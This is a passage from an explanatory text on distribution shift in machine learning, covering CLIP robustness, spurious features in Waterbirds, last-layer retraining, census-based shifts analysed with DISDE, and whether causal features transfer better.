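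The answer therefore seems to depend on the shift. CLIP needs renditions in its training data to do well on renditions, but varied photographs are enough to give it much of its advantage on other photographs. The two explanations may also overlap. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), on reconstructing medical scans, suggests that diverse training data help because they are more likely to include something close to each test example. Udandarao (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found a similar dependence on familiarity for objects. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in the concept's frequency in the training data.

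On either explanation, the drawings are much easier than ImageNet models' scores suggest. An ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on photographs would lose about 54 points on ImageNet-Sketch, while CLIP, with the same accuracy on photographs, loses about 18. CLIP's training data in effect provide a huge mixed-training comparison, which suggests that at least 36 of the 54 points are lost because of the ImageNet model's training data.

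### Language models and several tests at once

If effective robustness were a general trait, a model that did better than expected on one shifted test would also do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using models from two language model families, OPT and OLMo2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on at most 128 examples from one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training.

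For each of these datasets $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint $t$ is

$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}}),$$

where the two $s$ terms are the accuracies on dataset $d$ and on the familiar data. This is much like effective robustness, with the model's own training runs as the baseline. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets and found no overall trend. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show a clearer pattern.

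The raw accuracies also vary in ways that no single scale of robustness can describe. After training on the dataset SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on familiar data and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0%. On SciTail, which comes from science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 60.7%. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, OLMo2 scored 69.6% and OPT 49.7%, which is chance level.

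The study covers only one task, and its models are small by current standards. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so some of the strong correlations may be accidental. Boglioni and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test data. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a model's robustness from a single shifted test.

Studies of newer vision-language models have found similar results. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose accuracy on familiar data differs by no more than one percentage point. In each pair, the model whose intermediate steps were better grounded in the images lost 4–7% less accuracy on shifted data.

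Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked models whether a given object was in a picture. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, the ranking by error on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by how often the models wrongly reported seeing suggested objects (a rank correlation of −0.15). If the questions about suggested objects were merely harder, the two rankings should have been similar.

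They therefore predict a model's error from two measurements on familiar images: its ordinary error, and its *reliance*, the extra error it makes when a cue such as the scene suggests the wrong answer. With one cue that misleads on a fraction $d$ of the questions,

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{ordinary error} + d \times \text{reliance}.$$

In a hypothetical example, one model has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 40 points, while another has an ordinary error of 15% and a reliance of 10 points. The first is more accurate overall when fewer than one in six questions are misleading, and above that share the second is.

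In a test of mostly misleading questions about new pictures from two collections, choosing a model by this formula gave an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by ordinary error alone. The formula brought no such improvement on a third collection, COCO, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted one.

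## Birds photographed on unusual backgrounds

A *spurious feature* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. A living room is one when it leads a model to report a remote control that isn't there. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the scenery behind the bird usually indicates which kind it is.

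They started with a collection of bird photographs that includes an outline of each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of a forest, or of a lake or ocean. In the training set, 95% of birds of each kind have the matching background:

| Group | Training images | Share |
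|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The bird still determines the label, so this is a covariate shift. It is also a subpopulation shift, because all four combinations of bird and background occur in training.

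Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their shares of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

### Why training picks up the background

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly, compared with 77% for always answering "landbird". The cue is especially strong on land, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1. The ratio would be 3.3 to 1 if the background carried no information. A classifier that has learned the training frequencies therefore needs very clear evidence from the bird to answer "waterbird" when the background is a forest.

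The background is also easy to learn, since it fills much of the picture and forests differ from water in colour and texture, but networks pick up other cues too. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reversed the task and trained a network to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. The network used the bird because it helped predict the label, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.2% after training on data in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated.

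Finally, getting the exceptions wrong adds little to the average loss, which ordinary training minimises, because the two rare groups make up only 5% of the images. When Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large parameters, the network classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 35.7% in its worst group. Without the strong penalty, it classified all the training images correctly but still failed on many new exceptions. It had probably memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning much that would help with others.

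### Training for the worst group

To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues changed what training minimises. Their method, Group DRO, looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest value of

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. This also guards against any change in the groups' proportions, because the average loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss on the worst of them. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

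Group DRO did not work well by itself. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without Group DRO. Weighting the groups has little effect on a network that fits every training image, as Byrd and Lipton found with importance weights. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training with the same penalty got 37.8% and 21.3%.

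The method needs a group label for every training image and some examples from every group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training data contained no birds on the "wrong" background.

### Are the rare groups harder?

A duck in front of a forest might be harder to recognise than a duck on a lake, whatever the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different backgrounds. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey:

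| Training images | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, grey test |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first two rows are in effect a mixed-training comparison, because the birds and the number of images are the same and only some of the backgrounds differ. Balanced backgrounds raise worst-group accuracy by 18.1 points, which is the shift part. Average accuracy under ordinary training was about 98% in a similar experiment, so the difficulty part is around 6 points. Unusual scenery probably causes only some of that, because the worst group scores no higher than 95.5% even without scenery. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap on grey images to the smaller number of waterbirds in training.

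All the networks did well on grey images, including the one trained without any birds on the wrong background. Apparently they could recognise the birds but relied on the background when the two conflicted.

### Refitting only the last layer

A ResNet-50 turns each image $x$ into 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$, called features. The last layer computes a score from a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, and the sign of the score decides between the two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the layers that compute $\phi$, threw away $w$ and $b$, and fitted new values by logistic regression. They used about 500 held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

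Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as when backgrounds were balanced throughout training. Across eight combinations of training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting and from 88.0% to 93.1% after.

When full retraining on new data raises accuracy, the network may have learned new features or only reweighted its old ones. Freezing the features rules out the first explanation, so the original network must already have computed the features it needed but weighted them badly. The 500 images could hardly have taught it to recognise birds, since a network trained on them from scratch reached only 35.6%.

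The original network's scores also fit this account. Its score for a full picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In an invented example, a duck contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the forest behind it contributes −3, so the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". If refitting reduces the forest's contribution to −1, the total becomes +1 and the network correctly answers "waterbird".

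Ignoring the background lowered average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps prediction on the training distribution. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a structural failure than to underspecification.

Most of the useful features came from ImageNet, as further experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues show:

| Data used to train the features | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, refitted last layer |
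|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without the rare groups | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet only | | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

A network trained only on Waterbirds did little better than chance on its worst group, even after refitting. With under 5,000 training images, it may not have learned to recognise the birds at all. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, refitting a network without ImageNet pre-training raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. With enough data, then, a network can learn the right features despite a misleading cue.

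Some shortcuts are harder to remove by refitting only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture when its texture and shape conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Group labels and other kinds of shift

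Someone has to label the backgrounds of the 500 images, which requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem. Later methods relax this requirement. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) refits the last layer on held-out images with the usual imbalance, giving more weight to those the original network gets wrong. Most of these belong to the rare groups, so the weights roughly balance the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* examines why refitting can help even when the held-out data are imbalanced, but its experiments did not support the explanation it tested.

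Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In their main comparison no method had group labels, so last-layer refitting could balance only the classes. Worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets was as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.8% |
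| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| Living17 (subtypes missing from training) | 27.7% | 26.3% |

The large gain on CheXpert probably has little to do with spurious features, because ordinary training with equal sampling of the classes reached 74.3%. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. The loss there may be due to the missing group labels, since Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% when they balanced the groups.

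For each kind of shift, Yang and colleagues also averaged the effect of rebalancing only the classifier. It added 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with rare classes. It added nothing where some kinds of example were rare in every class, and it lowered the score by 0.4 points where the test contained kinds that were absent from training. Better weights on the existing features are apparently not enough in the last two cases.

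### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its experiment show a drain. A model that relies on drains therefore performs best on patients who have the least need for it, because they are already being treated.

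Researchers usually measure such models by AUC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an earlier model with an AUC of 0.94 on cases with drains and 0.77 on cases without. The paper's own model scored 0.85 and 0.77, respectively.

These gaps don't prove that the models relied on drains, because the two sets of patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model's AUC differed significantly between men and women, but not when drains were equally common in both groups of the test set. It concludes that drains cause much of the difference. However, balancing the drains also balances anything correlated with them, including severity. Refitting the last layer on a set where drains are unrelated to the diagnosis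 would be a more direct test.

### Large pretrained models

The largest pretrained vision models do well on Waterbirds. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7% for a version with 21 million parameters and 94.9% for one with 1.1 billion. Both figures come from pictures cropped to the centre, where the pasted birds tend to be. With random crops, the small version scored 32.4%, so cropping may help more on Waterbirds than it would on ordinary photographs.

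In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, CLIP scored only 31.5% on its worst group. Its average was also low, at 60.0%, so it may have had trouble with the categories themselves. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions were more robust than smaller ones.

CounterAnimals is a set of real animal photographs on common and uncommon backgrounds, designed to expose CLIP's reliance on scenery. All the CLIP models in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) lost more than 5 points on the uncommon backgrounds. Isolating the animal from its background hardly changed the gap for some models, with one still losing about 10 points and another about 6. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion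 between similar categories. The photographs with uncommon backgrounds seem to be harder for reasons unrelated to the background.

Models that answer questions about pictures also follow misleading cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of such a cue, for example an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. They generated new pictures with and without each cue, and kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. Fifteen models, all now superseded, scored between 15% and 38% on the original pictures, where random guessing would score 41%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o's low score follows from the choice of questions it had already got wrong, but the other models also did worse than chance, which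 suggests that the cues misled them and not just that the questions were hard.

They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL, on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on about 25 questions with different cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it was capable of answering most of these questions. But every training question had a tempting wrong answer, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the obvious choice. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which is consistent with this.

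## Predictions about people in different US states

Suppose a survey records people's ages and working hours. Among 45-year-olds who work full time, 80% in state A earn more than $50,000 a year, but only 40% in state B do. A model trained in A predicts a high income for everyone in this group, so it is right 80% of the time in A and 40% in B. Predicting a low income for everyone in the group would be right 60% of the time in B, and no other prediction would do better. Training on labels from B can therefore recover 20 of the 40 percentage points of accuracy lost. No model with these inputs can recover the other 20, because incomes in this group are closer to an even split in B.

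The shift between states is concept shift, meaning that the same inputs are associated with different outcomes depending on the state. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a duck is a waterbird whatever the background.

As with "soda" and "pop", training one model on both states doesn't help unless the data record the state. In an equal mix, 60% of the group have a high income, so the best single prediction is still a high income. A comparison with a model trained on this mix would attribute zero points to shift and 40 points to difficulty, which is twice the true figure for difficulty. A model that knows the state can make a different prediction in each, which lowers $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound from 0.8 to 0.6.

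Concept shift often comes from something the data leave out. Suppose that in both states, 90% of the group's graduates and 30% of its other members earn more than $50,000. If five in six people in the group are graduates in A and one in six in B, the overall shares come to exactly 80% and 40%. Once the data record who has a degree, the relation between inputs and income is the same in both states, and only the frequency of the inputs differs. A model trained in A alone then does better in B than any model without this variable could:

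| Training data | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 40% |
| Equal mix, state not recorded | 80% | 40% |
| Equal mix, state recorded | 80% | 60% |
| A only, degree recorded | 87% | 73% |

### Census records

Real data of this kind come from the American Community Survey, a compulsory survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used its public records to create five prediction tasks, released in a software package called folktables. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The accuracies below are for the whole country in 2018. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are a standard method for tables of data.

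| Task | Always giving the commoner answer | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance (low earners under 65) | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address a year ago (ages 18 to 35) | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employed | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% |

A good model gets 20% to 35% of the answers wrong even without any shift. Much of this error is probably irreducible, since a person's age and occupation don't determine how far away they work.

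The frequency of the outcome also affects how hard it seems to make predictions for a group. Folktables was meant to replace an older dataset drawn from a 1994 survey. At that time, 76% of the population and 88% of Black people had incomes below $50,000. A standard model trained on the older dataset was 85% accurate overall and 91.4% accurate for Black people. Most of the difference arises because a smaller share of Black people earned above that threshold, so always predicting a low income would also be right more often for them. The stop-and-frisk data had a similar problem with base rates.

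When Ding and colleagues trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from another, accuracy could rise or fall. The distribution shift may therefore be large even when accuracy drops only slightly.

### Splitting a drop by what changed

The method of Cai and colleagues, called DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), divides a rise in error according to whether the inputs or their relation to the outcome changed. It starts from the model's error rate on people with inputs $x$, written $r_P(x)$ in the training state and $r_Q(x)$ in the test state. These two rates can be compared only for kinds of people who live in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ with density

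$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which is high only where both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are high. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{more hard examples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs rare in training}}.$$

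The "more hard examples" term compares the model's performance on the training state's typical residents with its performance on the kinds of people found in both states, using the training state's outcomes for both. It is large if the model already did badly on those shared kinds of people. The "changed relation" term keeps the mix of people fixed and switches from the training state's outcomes to the test state's. The "inputs rare in training" term compares performance on the shared kinds of people with performance on everyone in the test state, using the test state's outcomes for both. It is large if the model does badly on people who were rare in its training data.

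Nobody can draw a sample from $S$, but giving the right weights to the people in each state has the same effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on labelled people from each state, leaving out anyone used to train it. This gives $\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]$.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the inputs which state a person comes from. With equal samples, its probability for the test state, $\pi(x)$, estimates $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$.
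3. Weight each person from the training state by $\pi(x)$ and each person from the test state by $1-\pi(x)$. The weighted average errors estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$.
4. Subtract to get the three terms.

For example, if retired farmers make up 30% of one state's sample and 10% of the other's, $\pi(x)$ is 0.25 for them. After weighting, they count for $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ in the first sample and $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$ in the second, so the two samples match. These weights never exceed 1, whereas the importance weights used for covariate shift can be very large.

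Cai and colleagues tested the method on a shift whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia in 2018, leaving out education on purpose, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%.

| Term | Points of accuracy lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More hard examples | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Changed relation | 6.29 | 0.97 |
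| Inputs rare in training | 1.35 | 0.68 |

DISDE correctly attributed three quarters of the performance loss to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome. With education added as an input, the model retrained on West Virginia alone scored 70% in Maryland.

The inputs $x$ can also be the features inside a neural network. Cai and colleagues examined a feature-matching method this way on the FMoW satellite images. With ordinary training, changes in the features accounted for all of the roughly 7-point loss. Feature matching cut that part to 1.7 points, but a changed relation between features and labels now accounted for 5.3 points, so the total barely changed. Zhao and colleagues had shown in theory that matching features could have this effect.

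### DISDE and mixed training

Everyone in the invented group of 45-year-olds has the same inputs, so DISDE would attribute all 40 points of the drop to the changed relation. That is correct, but training on labels from B can recover only 20 of those points. DISDE identifies what changed between the states, while a mixed-training comparison estimates how much accuracy new training data would restore.

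| | DISDE | Mixed-training comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed from the test state | Enough to measure errors | Enough to train on and to test with |
| Extra training | A classifier that tells the states apart | A new version of the model |
| Needs similar people in both states | Yes | No |
| Main source of bias | A poor classifier | Too few new examples, or one model having to fit both states |

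A few hundred labels may be enough for DISDE but far too few to retrain a model. DISDE fails if the two states have no kinds of people in common, because the shared distribution is then empty. It also works only for errors that can be averaged over individuals, which rules out worst-group accuracy. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between "more hard examples" and "inputs rare in training" can be somewhat arbitrary.

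The quality of the second classifier matters most, because a weak one makes concept shift look more important than it is. If the classifier could not tell the states apart at all, every person would get the same weight, and the entire drop would count as concept shift even if only the inputs had changed.

### Which kind of shift is most common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to shifts between states, cities and years. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) They also tested 22 training methods, each with 200 settings, on seven selected shifts, and measured how well accuracy on the training distribution predicted accuracy on the test distribution:

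| Task | Shift | Points lost | Share from changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
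| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift themselves by changing the mix of ages. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers appear, at best, only in the two cases where the inputs changed more than the relation between inputs and outcomes. This makes sense because a model that fits the training state's pattern more closely won't necessarily predict better where the pattern is different.

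Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in image and language tasks, because people label the data by looking at the same picture or text that the model receives. By contrast, a census form leaves out many local conditions that affect a person's income.

They also propose a measure called relative regret, which divides a model's error in the new place by the lowest error that any model of the same family achieves there, then subtracts 1. In the two-state example it is $0.6/0.4 - 1$, or 50%. Relative regret was small on five older benchmarks that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest, so a method that does well on them may not have been tested on a changed relation.

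Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to have found a different pattern in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from medicine, education, finance and public policy. Performance fell by anywhere from 1.25 points, for predicting incomes in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting pupils' answers in new schools. The drops were larger where the outcome's frequency had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but had no clear relation to the paper's measure of concept shift.

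The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In the two-state example, the share of people with high incomes falls from 80% to 40% because the relation between inputs and income has changed, so both studies could be measuring the same change under different names. Their tests also differ, since most TableShift tasks train on several regions or groups, while Liu and colleagues train on a single state or city, which gives a model more chance to learn patterns specific to that place.

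Gardner and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, but this figure pools all 15 tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others in both settings, which by itself would produce a correlation. The pooled correlation therefore doesn't contradict the weak relations that Liu and colleagues found within single shifts.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) expands the work by Liu and colleagues to cover eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed relations are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness still do no better than ordinary ones. The type of underlying model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than which possible shifts a robust method guarded against. In TableShift, robustness methods tended to shrink the gap between familiar and new data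 by lowering accuracy on familiar data, which has no practical benefit.

These shifts remain hard to handle in work from 2025 and 2026. Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, find that neural networks for tabular data often perform worse as data change over time, and trace part of the problem to how researchers split the data for training and validation. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses data from other states to estimate the share of people in a state who earn more than $50,000. Its confidence intervals are more reliable than those of earlier weighting methods, but they still miss the true share too often for California, New York and Tennessee. *ShapShift* (2026) uses 250 shifts between states and years to test a method for explaining changes in a model's average prediction. That average can change without any loss of accuracy,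 for instance when a state has more high earners.

### Do causes transfer better than other features?

If missing or unstable variables are the problem, one option is to use only inputs that cause the outcome. The argument is that a cause has the same effect everywhere, while other correlations may change from place to place. For example, smoking raises the risk of diabetes in any state, but whether people with diabetes have health insurance depends on local rules.

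Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used earlier research to sort each task's features into groups. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them. "Arguably causal" features include these and others whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. For diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, and obesity was arguably causal. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. Of the 23 features in the income task, 15 were arguably causal, and only 4 of those were causal.

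Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy on both familiar and new data in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features came last. The causal models often did little more than predict the more common outcome. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more from familiar to new data than the full models' accuracy did. Their drop was smaller in only one task, hospital deaths, where they predicted the same outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features helped in all five tasks that had any.

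Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they repeated the tests with single features added or removed, and with 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these selections beat the full feature set. The exception was predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where some models improved without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study. Special-purpose causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

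Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out in their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, that many of the "causal" features had some of the largest concept shifts, including race and place of birth in the income data. A true cause can behave this way if its effect depends on something missing from the data. For example, the effect of a person's birthplace may depend on the local job market. Many of the non-causal features, however, were stable across domains, so leaving them out only discarded information.

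They illustrate when causal features should win with a simple model. Leaving $x$ as the cause and using just one non-causal feature $r$, it is

$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $s = 1$ in training and may change in testing. Let $b = 1$, and let $x$, $r$ and the noise be independent with mean zero and variance 1. A model that uses both features learns the coefficient 1 for $r$, so its mean squared error in testing is $1 + (1-s)^2$. A model that uses only $x$ has an error of $1 + s^2$.

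| Strength $s$ in testing | Both features | Cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Leaving out the non-causal correlation helps only if it loses more than half its strength. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) similarly argues that a benchmark is a useful test of causal methods only if such correlations reverse or become much weaker in the test data.

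Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. They suggest that using all the features works well if the test data differ only in how common each kind of person is, because the best predictor is then the same everywhere. That may explain the loss of about one point between regions on the income task, but it can't explain the shift from California to Puerto Rico. In practice, a feature is worth using unless there is a specific reason to expect its relation to the outcome to change.

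### New variables, new labels and wider sampling

When the relation has changed, adding a missing variable may restore the lost accuracy, as education did in Maryland. Liu and colleagues looked for a variable that could explain the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. They fitted separate models for the two places, weighted towards the kinds of people found in both, and used a small decision tree to find the groups on which the models disagreed most. One was college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the survey, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

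The same variable made no significant difference for the shift between California and South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may not explain another. The result also doesn't prove that English skills cause the income gap. People in California with poor English may earn less for several reasons, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans. Those predictions will often be correct whatever the reason.

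Sometimes the right variable is present in the new data but means something different there. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When its developers moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Their tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After they corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. Retraining on the new hospital's data might have hidden the mistake.

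If no available variable explains the change, the model needs labelled data from the new place. Liu and colleagues compared adding labelled data on 250 randomly chosen people in Puerto Rico with adding 250 from the region of the data where the two models disagreed. The targeted data helped more, though they call the result preliminary and warn that collecting extra data on particular groups can raise privacy concerns. Even a small labelled sample from the new place helped in choosing a model's settings.

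Retraining a model for everyone can worsen predictions for people the old model still predicted well. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, a model trained in Nebraska to predict public insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. Full retraining raised its AUC from 69.2 to 73.0, where 100 is perfect. Updating it only for the subgroup in which the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, and only with respect to demographic variables, raised the AUC to 74.8, though the margins of error for 73.0 and 74.8 overlap. Full retraining also made predictions worse for some people, which an average can hide.

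When the inputs have changed and the relation has not, the remedy depends on whether the training data contain any of the people who are now common. Cai and colleagues tested this with employment models for the general population, trained on samples with too many people aged 25 or under:

| Training sample | Loss from more hard examples | Loss from changed relation | Loss from inputs rare in training | Accuracy before | Remedy | Accuracy after |
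|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody over 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 66% | More people of all ages | 73% |
| Too few people over 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 69% | Reweighting | 80% |

Reweighting avoids the cost of a new survey, but it works only if the sample includes some older people, just as the bird-naming app needed some winter pictures.

In the sample with nobody over 25, wider sampling recovered only about 7 of the 17 points lost. The reweighted model reached 80% on the same population, so if both models had the same inputs, at least 7 of the other 10 points were also avoidable. Using only a mixed-training comparison, we would attribute all 10 to difficulty.

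## Chemical elements left out of training

Cai and colleagues left everyone over 25 out of their training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, did this with chemical elements. For example, they removed every compound that contains magnesium, trained models to predict a property of the remaining crystals, and tested them on the magnesium compounds. They ran more than 700 tests of this kind.

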